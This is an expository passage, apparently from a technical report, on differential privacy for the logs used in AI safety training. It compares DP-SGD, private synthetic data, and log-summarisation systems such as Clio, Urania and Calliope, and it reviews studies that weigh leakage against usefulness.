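Privasis uses no user logs. Differential privacy lets a company learn from its logs while mathematically limiting what anyone can infer about any one record. This limit makes the results only slightly less useful when the company wants to know what thousands of users have in common. The loss is much greater when the company is looking for a failure that only a few users have encountered, because a pattern found in five conversations is hard to distinguish from private information about five people.

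### What epsilon and delta promise

Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output with some randomness in it, such as a trained model, a set of synthetic conversations or a table of counts. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D could be the logs with Ruth's conversation and D′ the same logs without it. S is any set of outcomes an observer might look for, such as all the models that complete "working nights at" with the Marrowby glassworks. The privacy budget ε limits how much her conversation can raise the probability of that outcome. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718, plus a small extra probability δ. The same limit holds with D and D′ swapped, so her conversation can't make an outcome much less probable either.

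The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 2,981 when ε = 8. Suppose Ruth's foreman thinks there is an even chance that her email was in the training set. Ignoring δ, a model trained with ε = 1 can raise his confidence to 73% at most, while one trained with ε = 8 could in principle raise it to 99.97%. These are upper limits, and most real attacks fall far short of them. A model with ε = 8 may therefore protect Ruth quite well in practice, but its formal guarantee is too weak to ensure that.

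δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each conversation in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million conversations and δ at one in a million, it would publish one of them on average.

Under this definition, anything a company computes from a differentially private output keeps the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the logs. The company can therefore train ten models on one private synthetic dataset without weakening the guarantee. But each new procedure that does go back to the logs uses more of the privacy budget, so two releases with ε = 1 from the same conversations together have ε = 2.

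### How DP-SGD limits one example

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the model's parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

It then adds the shortened gradients together, adds random noise, and updates the parameters θ:

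θ_new = θ − (η / B) × [Σ ḡᵢ + σCz]

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length, η is the step size, B is the batch size, and z is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each parameter. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to the most any one example can contribute.

Suppose C is 1 and Ruth's example, being unusual, has a gradient of length 5. DP-SGD shortens it to 1, but leaves an ordinary complaint about work, with a gradient of length 0.4, unchanged. If σ is 0.6, the noise on each parameter is comparable to the largest change Ruth could cause, which hides her contribution. If 1,000 examples in a batch have gradients pointing the same way, their sum is far larger than the noise, and the model learns from them. But clipping weakens the most surprising examples most, and these may be the most useful ones for safety training.

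Each step uses a little of the privacy budget, and a method called accounting calculates the total, taking into account that Ruth's example is in only a small share of the batches. Simple addition over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.1 each would give a total ε of 100, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. A standard theorem reduces this to about 27 while adding one in a million to δ, and newer numerical methods usually give an even lower total.

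Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, used such a method to choose how much noise to add. With a total privacy budget of 1, they needed a noise multiplier of 0.808 for a dataset of 14,167 records and 0.620 for one of 160,800. A company with more data can give the same protection with less noise, mainly because each record is less likely to be in any one batch.

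### Protecting one conversation or one person

So far a record has meant one conversation, but Ruth may have had 300 and mentioned her illness in most of them, so removing one barely changes what a model could learn about her. If the guarantee for one conversation is ε, it weakens to kε for k conversations, so a strict-looking ε of 0.1 becomes 30 for all of Ruth's conversations.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Google's image tools, reports a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ at zero. That bound is very strict for one conversation, but it rises to 8 for a designer with 200 conversations in the data.

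User-level protection treats everything one person wrote as a single record. The company has to cap how much each person can contribute. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, does this for counts of topics. If z lists how much one user adds to each topic, the program replaces it with

V = Bz / max(B, ‖z‖₁)

where ‖z‖₁ is the user's total and B is the cap. With a cap of 10, someone whose conversations add up to 300 counts as 10, divided among the topics in the same proportions. The noise must now be large enough to hide a contribution of 10 instead of 1, so it is ten times as large for the same ε. The company loses information twice, first by shrinking what heavy users contribute and then by adding more noise to everyone's total. It can lower the cap to reduce the noise, but then it discards more. DP-SGD can protect users in the same way,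 by computing and clipping one gradient per person.

User-level protection also requires the company to know which conversations came from the same person. If it removes user IDs too early, it can no longer apply the cap, but it can avoid this by keeping a random code for each user until training ends. Neither kind of protection covers what other people write about Ruth. If her foreman asks a chatbot how to handle an employee who keeps calling in sick, that conversation counts as his record, so her guarantee doesn't limit what a model learns from it.

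### Which parts of alignment researchers have made private

Safety training uses several kinds of data, and most earlier methods protect only some of them. According to Gao and Yang, Wu and colleagues published a private version of reinforcement learning in 2023. It works only with the PPO algorithm. Developers have since adopted other methods, such as DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Those methods would need a different private procedure.

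Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) instead protected the preference labels, which record which of two answers someone chose. Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this protection to all the labels from one person. Neither method protects the prompts or answers, so neither would do much for Ruth, whose sensitive information is in what she wrote. The label shows only that a reviewer preferred the reply that asked whether she was safe. Label privacy is more useful when users supply the labels themselves, since a thumbs-up can reveal what someone believes or wants to hear.

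Yu and colleagues (2024) protected the instructions that users write. They fine-tuned a language model on real instructions with differential privacy, had it write new ones, and used only the new ones for annotation and training. The annotators' preferences remain unprotected, but they concern synthetic instructions. This method comes closest to what Ruth needs, because contractors would never see her words. The company would still have to keep her conversation long enough to train the model that writes the replacements.

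These methods protect only the data used in that stage of training. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a one-billion-parameter model, argues that calling a model private because of its fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorised personal information from the web. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. This shows that private pretraining is possible, though one billion parameters is small for a chatbot, and the trade-offs could be quite different for a leading model.

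This objection is weaker for someone in Ruth's position. If the company uses her conversation only for fine-tuning, private fine-tuning is enough to limit what the model reveals about it. She would need private pretraining if the company also pretrained on chats, or if a website had published her email.

### DPPrefSyn and the missing price of privacy

Gao and Yang aim to protect the prompts, answers and labels together. Their method, DPPrefSyn, learns from private data what kinds of answers people prefer, then uses these preferences to label answers to public prompts.

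It starts from the usual preference formula, σ(s(A) − s(B)). If the reward s is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the formula becomes σ(θ · d), where θ is the vector of weights and d is the difference between the two answers' features. People with similar tastes should have similar weights, so their d vectors should point in similar directions.

DPPrefSyn embeds each prompt with each of its two answers, and subtracts one embedding from the other to get d. A private version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, reduces each d from about a thousand numbers to 20. A private clustering algorithm then sorts the records into five groups. To test whether clustering can separate different preferences, Gao and Yang simulated some annotators who preferred answers for schoolchildren and others who preferred answers for doctoral students. The clustering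 separated the two almost perfectly, although in this test it ran without noise.

The program next trains a reward model for each group with DP-SGD. Each record belongs to only one group, so the privacy losses of the five models don't accumulate. Dimension reduction and clustering each use 0.25 of the total ε of 2, which leaves 1.5 for each reward model.

The last step uses no private text. A chat model writes five answers to each public prompt. The program then picks one of the groups at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked, and uses that group's reward model to score the answers. It pairs the best answer with the worst and discards the pair if their scores are too close. The remaining pairs form a synthetic dataset that a company can use to train any number of models.

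The proof has a small gap. The algorithm as written picks groups according to their exact sizes, which depend on the private data, but the proof allocates no privacy budget to them. Adding noise to five counts would use very little of the budget. Gao and Yang also set δ to exactly one divided by the number of records, which is looser than it should be.

The main result comes from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the ones people had preferred in the test data. With ε = 2, the model trained on DPPrefSyn's data won 56.48% of the comparisons. The paper's introduction contrasts this with 37.02% for "fine-tuning on real data", but that model was also trained with DP-SGD at ε = 2, so the gap doesn't show that privacy improved the model. The full results separate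 the effects of the noise and the method.

| Win rate after training | Question answering (OpenAssistant) | Anthropic-HH | Summaries (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.11% | 12.14% | 11.64% |
| Real data, no noise | 8.20% | 38.72% | 64.52% |
| Real data, ε = 2 | 6.18% | 37.02% | 62.02% |
| DPPrefSyn, no noise | 12.36% | 57.53% | 72.20% |
| DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 | 11.04% | 56.48% | 68.54% |

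Comparing DPPrefSyn with and without noise is the right way to measure how much privacy reduces performance. The noise lowers performance slightly, by about one percentage point on Anthropic-HH and 3.7 points on summaries. DPPrefSyn's 19-point advantage over the real data comes from something other than the noise, since it is just as large when neither method uses any.

Most of the gain probably comes from the quality of the answers. The real dataset contains answers of mixed quality, while DPPrefSyn's come from an already aligned LLaMA chat model. Training Pythia just to imitate the preferred synthetic answers brought it to 55.21%, and learning from the preference pairs added only 1.3 points.

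Gao and Yang tested this explanation with a fairer baseline on the question-answering data, at ε = 4. When private training on the real prompts also used answers from the LLaMA chat model, its win rate rose from 6.12% to 9.52%, compared with 11.85% for DPPrefSyn. Better answers therefore account for more than half of the gap. In another test, DPPrefSyn scored 10.39% with the same prompts as the baseline, so its public prompts also helped a little. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the baseline used only half of the private records for each stage of training, which simplified the privacy accounting, while DPPrefSyn learned from all of them.

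The choice of chat model matters far more than the noise. The next table shows win rates on the question-answering data at ε = 4 for three newer models.

| Model being trained | Real data | DPPrefSyn, answers by Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | DPPrefSyn, answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.92% | 86.52% | 51.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.06% | 36.24% | 36.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.79% | 60.25% | 42.28% |

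With answers from Llama, DPPrefSyn did worse than the real data for two of the three models. Switching to answers from Qwen raised the first model's score by 35 points, while removing all the noise changed DPPrefSyn's scores by less than two points. Removing the noise from training on real data changed scores by between 3.8 and 13.3 points. DPPrefSyn seems to tolerate noise better because DP-SGD on the real data has to add noise to billions of parameters, while each of DPPrefSyn's reward models has only 20 weights.

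This also limits how much a company can learn from its logs with DPPrefSyn. A hundred weights can capture a preference for supportive answers over curt ones, but not how a request to polish an email may hide suicidal thoughts. Ruth's message can't be used to create a new prompt either, because all the prompts are public. If none of them resembles her conversation, the training data won't include one like it.

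To measure how much the logs contribute, the developer could run the same pipeline without private data, either using a public reward model or choosing the preferred answer at random. Gao and Yang's baseline with ε = 0 is the untrained model, so comparing against it doesn't separate the effect of the private preferences from the effect of good answers. Their judge also gave a single verdict covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a higher win rate on Anthropic-HH doesn't establish that the model became safer.

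The team also ran a membership inference attack on the trained models. The attack scored 0.62 to 0.70 against direct private training at ε = 4. Against DPPrefSyn it scored about 0.51, close to guessing, and the attack did no better when DPPrefSyn used no noise. Using the data indirectly was evidently enough to defeat this attack. The noise protects against attacks nobody has tried yet, and a test like this can't measure that protection.

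### Private synthetic text

Preference pairs are of little use to a developer who wants to read examples of what users write or to train a harm classifier. For those tasks, the company needs synthetic messages. The most direct approach is to fine-tune a generator on the logs with DP-SGD and then sample from it. Unlike the generator trained on film reviews in the previous section, this one has a differential privacy guarantee, which limits how well any attack can do. The company can also generate as many messages as it likes without using more of the privacy budget. But the company needs access to the generator's parameters, and the training is expensive.

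Aug-PE, published by Xie and colleagues in 2024, needs neither. A language model that has never seen the logs writes thousands of candidate texts. The program matches each private text to the candidate closest to it in meaning, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest noisy counts, and the process repeats. Suppose that a candidate about an exhausted shift worker gets 400 matches and one with a veiled hint of suicide gets 3. If the noise is typically around ten matches, the program will keep the first and may well drop the second, even though the second is the one that safety researchers need.

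*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Aug-PE becomes slow when the texts are on users' devices, since every device has to vote in each round. Its alternative, Fre-E2T, needs the devices only twice. Each device computes an embedding of its text, reduces it to fewer numbers, and works out which cell of a randomly placed grid it falls into. The system keeps only the cells that contain many texts and computes a noisy average of the embeddings in each. A model then turns these averages into text.

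Two servers run by separate operators do the counting, so no company has to hold the raw conversations, and there is no central database of chats for an intruder or a court to obtain. DP-SGD does not remove that risk. The method works only if the two operators don't collude, and it assumes that each user holds a single text. Bao and colleagues report that its output was about as useful as that of the best centralised method on four datasets.

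Fre-E2T goes further than differential privacy in hiding rare texts. Ordinary differential privacy allows a generator to write something very close to Ruth's message by chance, as long as it would have been about as likely to do so without her message. Bao and colleagues consider this undesirable and add a second guarantee. If fewer than t private texts are within a distance r of a given text, then with high probability the output should contain nothing near that text. This protects Ruth well, but it also means that the synthetic data will, by design, leave out the unusual failures a developer may be looking for.

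### Summaries of logs with and without a guarantee

Developers often need only an overview of their logs, not individual messages. Anthropic built Clio for this. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one heavy user can't form a group alone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) defines private information broadly enough to include anything that points to a village of 100 people or a business of 15, which might well cover Marrowby's glassworks.

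Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated spam accounts that no single conversation would have revealed. Staff also used it to watch for unexpected problems after launches and to find conversations that safety classifiers had wrongly flagged or missed. In a test on about 19,500 synthetic chats, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

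Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues write that its detailed descriptions make it hard to give a formal privacy guarantee, and they rely on tests instead. They found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations. But *CLIOPATRA* reports that an outside attacker could recover illnesses from invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and that Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the successful attacks. According to the same paper, an independent audit for a pilot that Anthropic announced in August 2026 failed to identify any user, though the audit didn't consider this kind of attacker.

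Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) produces similar summaries with a formal privacy guarantee by replacing each step that could reveal a conversation. A private algorithm finds the centres of the clusters, and the program drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, so it couldn't repeat Ruth's words even if it ignored every instruction.

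Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of conversations. The table shows how much the topics in the two sets of summaries overlapped. Each privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the four parts of the process that use one.

| Total ε | Overlap in topics |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 |
| 17 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.271 |
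| 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. The paper calls the strictest setting "high privacy", although its total ε of 5 is not especially strict. The team suspects that the private clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but couldn't tell which.

A language model preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, which seems to contradict the table. But when the model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. A short summary of a common theme may read better even if it leaves out most of what people talked about.

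Even a weak guarantee helped against the attack in *CLIOPATRA*. With Clio, the attacker was always right when it was confident of an illness. With Urania at ε = 25, its confident guesses were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the language model. At ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time, so an ε that large offers little protection.

Google has since improved on Urania. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) drop the private clustering, which they blame for much of the loss. A language model summarises each conversation and picks keywords without a fixed list. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps only those keywords whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. Another model proposes topics from these keywords, and the process repeats within each topic. In tests with ε between 0.1 and 10, Calliope's descriptions matched the texts in their clusters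 better than Urania's did, especially when ε was small. The tests used bank queries, film reviews and similar short texts, so it is unclear how well the result applies to long chatbot conversations.

When Calliope runs with a very small privacy budget, no keywords pass the threshold, and the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list will look sensible, but it will contain topics that people are generally likely to discuss, whether or not they appear in the conversations. A safety team looking for unexpected failures could easily take such a list as evidence that there are none.

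Neither of Google's systems can do everything Clio does. An analyst who sees a worrying cluster in Clio can refer it to the safety team for investigation. A differentially private system can publish a cluster's topic and approximate size, but not which conversations belong to it, because that would reveal something about each conversation. Cohen and colleagues leave user-level protection to later work, as Urania does.

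### Why rare failures disappear

Suppose a company counts how many conversations show each kind of failure. To each count it adds Laplace noise of scale 1, a random number that is more likely to be near zero than far from it, and it publishes a kind of failure only if the noisy count is above 20. The threshold is necessary because even the name of a failure can reveal something. If Ruth's were the only conversation in which a request for a sick note hid suicidal thoughts, listing that category would show that she, or someone like her, was in the data.

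For a failure with n conversations, the chance that it appears is

½ e^−(20 − n) if n is below 20

1 − ½ e^−(n − 20) if n is 20 or more

A failure seen in 5 conversations appears in the output about once in 6.5 million attempts. One seen in 15 conversations appears 0.3% of the time, one seen in 20 appears half the time, and one seen in 30 appears 99.998% of the time. The rule that hides five people with a rare illness also hides five people whom the chatbot has encouraged to harm themselves, and the program cannot distinguish the two cases.

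The calculation assumes that each person contributes one conversation, which counts towards one failure. The noise then corresponds to ε = 1. If each person can contribute up to ten conversations, user-level protection at the same ε requires noise with a scale of 10, and the threshold has to rise to 200 to hide a lone user equally well. A failure seen in 30 conversations then has a chance of about 0.00000002 of passing the threshold, even if the conversations came from 30 different people.

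The company can avoid most of this loss by counting people instead of conversations, so that each person adds at most 1 to the count for any failure. The threshold of 20 then works as before for a single failure. The noise still has to grow with the number of failures one person can be counted under, but few people will run into many different ones.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that a large company should analyse more conversations, because the noise doesn't grow with the dataset while the number of failures does. A failure that occurs five times per million conversations would stay hidden in a sample of one million, but six million conversations should contain about 30 cases, which will usually be enough to detect it. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania on 2.1 million conversations from Gemini, so analyses of this size are practical. But they were studying what people use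 image tools for, where the interesting groups are large, and they dropped any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

They also drew their conversations at random, which strengthens the privacy guarantee because any given conversation may not be in the sample. But covering rare failures requires a larger sample. If a failure affects 500 conversations and the company samples 2% of all its conversations, only about ten of the 500 will be in the sample.

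A larger sample also requires a more accurate detector. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, it will produce about 60 false alarms in six million conversations, twice the number of real cases, 30. Sometimes there are also no more conversations to add. In the first days after a release, or in a language with few speakers, a dangerous failure may have happened only five times, and the company would want to know about it before it has happened 30 times.

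The threshold matters much less when the company already knows what to look for. Razeghi fixes the list of topics before looking at the protected data, so the topic names reveal nothing about anyone in that data. A company could do the same with a list of known failures and publish every noisy count, however small. With noise of scale 1, the noisy count for five cases would be between 2 and 8 about 95% of the time, which is precise enough for the company to notice if five cases became 20 after an update.

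A company could therefore let a small, trusted team search a restricted set of raw conversations for new kinds of failure, then track those failures in later logs using differentially private counts that many more staff can see. Someone would still have to read Ruth's conversation, or one like it, before adding "practical request hides suicidal thoughts" to the list. The privacy guarantee would protect the people counted later, but not the person whose conversation was read.

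## Testing privacy and alignment value together

Most of the evidence on redaction, rewriting and differential privacy comes from separate experiments with different data and measures. A company can't use it to weigh a small drop in a classifier's F1 score in one experiment against a less successful membership inference attack on film reviews in another. To compare the methods, it has to apply each one to the same text, train a model on each result, and test every model for both leakage and usefulness. Researchers have now done this with invented medical records, but apparently not with safety data.

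### Seven treatments of the same medical records

In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (October 2026) used a program called Synthea to generate 5,000 records of invented patients. The records were new, so the models are unlikely to have seen them before the experiment.

The team then made 100 canary records. Each has the same address, illnesses and medicines as a record in the training set, but a new name and one extra, made-up medicine, such as "Velfazvastatin", which is the planted secret. The canaries are split into five groups of 20, which appear 1, 4, 16, 32 and 64 times in the training data. This adds 2,340 records to the original 5,000, so canaries make up almost a third of the training data.

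The team worked with two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and the larger gpt-oss-20b. It tested each one untrained, trained it directly on the records, and tried five protections:

- redaction with OpenAI's Privacy Filter
- DP-SGD with ε = 8
- Goldfish, which leaves the text alone but doesn't train the model to predict about one token in four
- rewriting, as a plain paraphrase
- privacy-aware rewriting

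Goldfish uses the text before each token to determine whether to skip it. It therefore skips the same tokens in every copy of a record, so repetition doesn't fill in the skipped tokens.

All four of the study's main measures use perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th one. If a medicine's name has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10 and the chance that it writes the whole name is 1 in 10,000.

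| Measure | What the model sees | What it has to predict | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim perplexity | A canary record up to the secret | The invented medicine | High |
| Semantic perplexity | A question about which medicine the patient takes | The invented medicine | High |
| Held-out record perplexity | Records that were not in the training data | Every token | Low |
| Medication perplexity | An unseen record up to its last medicine | That medicine | Low |

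The appendix also reports exposure, the canary measure introduced in the first section, which is calculated here by ranking each secret against 6,300 other invented medicine names. The highest possible exposure is 12.6, and random ranking would give an average of about 1.4.

| Treatment | Exposure, Qwen | Secrets ranked first, Qwen | Exposure, gpt-oss | Secrets ranked first, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
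| No training | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Direct training | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Redaction | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 30% | 4.91 | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 24% | 4.03 | 6% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
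| DP-SGD | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

Redaction leaked about as much as direct training because Privacy Filter, which has no category for medicines, left the secrets in place. In one record printed in the paper, the filter also missed the patient's date of birth, though it removed her name, address and social security number.

Qwen, the smaller model, learned many of the secrets from a single appearance. After direct training, it had a 16% chance of writing a medicine it had seen in one record, and a 99% chance if it had seen 64 copies. After redaction, the chances were 7% and 94%. The larger model, gpt-oss, needed repetition. Its chance was about 1 in 37,000 after one appearance and 69% after 64.

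With DP-SGD, both models behaved almost as if they had never been trained on the secrets, even those with 64 copies. The formal guarantee is ε = 8 for one copy, but it weakens to ε = 512 for 64 copies, which is too weak to guarantee any protection. The observed protection was therefore much stronger than the formal guarantee.

Models trained with DP-SGD also learned less than those trained with most of the other methods, but the noise may not be the only reason. DP-SGD used about 512 records for each update, while the other methods used four. Zhao and colleagues state that every trained model went through the data twice, which means about 29 updates with DP-SGD and 3,670 with the others. A model updated so few times would probably learn little and reveal little even without noise. A run with the same large batches and no noise would separate the effect of the noise from that of having so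 few updates.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that, even with very little noise, its model needed about 2,700 steps to predict unseen text as well as it did after 1,200 steps without noise. A fair comparison would therefore let DP-SGD train for longer and account for the extra computing.

Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 gave a better balance. The trained models predicted medical records nearly as well as after direct training, and most of the secrets were gone. But Qwen still ranked 5 of the 100 secrets first. Among the canaries with 16 copies, it had a 0.5% chance of writing the most exposed secret and about a 1 in 100 billion chance of writing the next most exposed. An average over canaries can therefore look excellent while one patient remains exposed, and without a formal guarantee the company can't know which patient.

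The choice of rewriting model mattered as much as the instruction. When the small Qwen model did the privacy-aware rewriting, 24 secrets still ranked first. Newer GPT-5 versions protected privacy better, but the models trained on their rewrites didn't always predict records better. Summarising each record before rewriting it brought no consistent gain. Making five different rewrites of each record didn't either, and it cost more than training five times on one rewrite.

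Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a company could skip the training and have a strong model judge the rewritten text instead. The judge's privacy scores agreed well with the leakage in the trained Qwen model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But its quality scores correlated negatively with the trained model's capability (−0.64), so the rewrites it scored highest tended to produce worse models.

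One possible explanation is the format. The unseen test records are terse lists, but some rewrites turn the lists into fluent prose. A judge may prefer the prose, but training on it prepares the model badly for lists. Similarly, with chats, a judge might prefer a version of Ruth's conversation that corrects her typing and states her despair plainly, but a model trained on it would learn less about recognising someone who only hints at despair.

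### Limits of the medical comparison

The invented medicines are a hard test for redaction because redaction is meant to find identifiers, and a medicine isn't one. If the team had planted phone numbers instead, redaction would probably have looked very good. The medicines are an easy test for privacy-aware rewriting because the model is told to replace anything rare, and an invented medicine is extremely rare. Neither medicines nor phone numbers would show whether a method protects an ordinary detail such as Ruth's stomach bug.

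The team didn't test whether anyone could recognise a patient from the rewritten record. In the printed example, GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewrite gives the patient a new name, changes her age from 29 to 42 and removes the invented medicine. It keeps her miscarriage, heart disease, unstable housing and trouble with the law, a combination that an acquaintance might still recognise.

Rewriting can also change what a record means. The small Qwen model's version of the same record lists an ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous condition that the original doesn't mention. In a safety dataset, a change like this could make the attached answer wrong.

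People's messages also vary much more than these records, which are easy to learn because they all have the same layout. Chat data includes the model's replies as well. Each experiment used one random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

The biggest limitation is that perplexity doesn't measure safety. A model can be good at predicting medicines without learning to ask Ruth whether she is safe. Perplexity also isn't a reliable guide to whether a model tells the truth. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-J 6B models trained with and without DP on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The models trained with DP often had lower perplexity on science topics, but they wrote fewer true statements.

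For articles about recent AI systems, which GPT-J could not have known about before, 37.7% of its statements were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. Before either kind of training, 32.9% were correct. People who checked a sample also found more unsupported statements from the private model. A privately trained chatbot might similarly recognise a crisis but invent a helpline number, so a safety test should check the facts in its answers.

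Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts it saw 15 times in total. With ε = 13 or lower, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. They find that under DP-SGD, the error on rare and unusual examples is much larger than the average error.

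These results suggest, but don't establish, that private training would miss rare warning signs. A model has to learn a fictional capital word for word, but it can learn to ask whether someone is safe from thousands of different conversations. The risk of missing a rare pattern like Ruth's is greater.

### Studies that measured safety

A few studies have measured how private training affects safety. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) reports how often models complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones after fine-tuning on another task. Private fine-tuning weakened the models' safeguards less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The paper's explanation is that private training limits the influence of any single unsafe example, while ordinary training does not. That limit also reduces the influence of good examples, such as Ruth's.

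*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that training with a formal privacy guarantee for people's preferences scored close to ordinary preference training on several alignment benchmarks. A benchmark average can stay the same while a rare failure becomes more common, so this result is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than about cases like Ruth's.

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applied DP to supervised training, reward modelling and reinforcement learning on conversations between doctors and patients, then checked the answers to 500 prompts for harmful advice. Ordinary supervised training produced 1 harmful answer and ordinary reinforcement learning produced 6, while the fully private versions produced between 1 and 4. Bhujel concludes that the private method improved safety, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

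A clearer problem appeared on a test of biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe answers. Before training, the model answered "yes" to nearly everything and got 0.6% of the "no" questions right. Ordinary supervised training raised this to 52.6%, but versions trained with differential privacy (DP) reached only 5% to 13%. DP noise seems to have stopped training from correcting the bias toward "yes". Bhujel says the noise caused the bias, but the untrained model was even more biased. Safety training also tries to correct habits a model already has, such as flattery, so a joint test should check whether DP noise interferes with that too.

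*PrivMedChat*'s privacy tests can't show how much DP helped. Bhujel recovered none of the 25 canaries from any model, including those trained without DP, and the membership attacks performed close to chance in nearly every case. A leakage test can show that DP helped only if it succeeds against a model trained without DP.

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, measured privacy, utility and safety together. They added preference pairs in which the better answer withholds an invented identifier and the worse one reveals it. As they added more of these pairs, the share of test pairs in which a 270-million-parameter model preferred the harmless answer fell from 46.1% to 42.7%, a difference of about five pairs out of 150. A 2-billion-parameter model showed no steady decline.

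A membership attack on the larger model scored 0.80 without the privacy pairs and 0.60 with the most privacy pairs. On the harmlessness examples alone, it scored 0.80 and 0.81, so the original safety data remained as exposed as before. The overall score fell partly because the attack couldn't recognise the added pairs. Developers should therefore report leakage separately for each source of data.

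Riabi and colleagues' test of an extremism classifier is still the most direct evidence of how redaction affects a safety outcome. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) examines the related question of how much personal detail a prompt needs to contain. In a sample of WildChat prompts, it marked 135 of 152 names for removal but only 3 of 6 health details. The difference is consistent with health details mattering more to an answer than names do, though six is a very small sample.

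Synthetic data have clearer benefits for safety classifiers. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing synthetic examples from a moderation model's training data cut its F1 from 79.6 to 20.3 on the developers' own benchmark and from 70.3 to 49.2 on an outside one. The remaining data were public, so the experiment doesn't show how synthetic data compare with private logs.

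Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, trained a detector of health advice on either human-written public data or synthetic text. The F1 scores were almost equal, at 83.9% and 83.6%, but the detector trained on synthetic text found only 76.4% of the advice, compared with 81.3%, and made up for this with higher precision. Training first on a mixture of both and then on synthetic text alone raised F1 to 87.4%.

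However, synthetic text can be too uniform. *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* compares synthetic posts about suicide with real ones. A measure of content diversity varied far less among the synthetic posts (standard deviation 0.05) than among the posts in two of the real collections (0.17 and 0.75).

Tests on synthetic conversations can also mislead. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measures how often a detector ranks an attack above a harmless conversation. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on synthetic conversations but 0.695 on attacks written by people. Detectors trained on features of the synthetic conversations did no better than guessing on the human-written ones. Another existing model, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.997 on the same human-written set, so those attacks were detectable. A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would not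 have known which model to trust.

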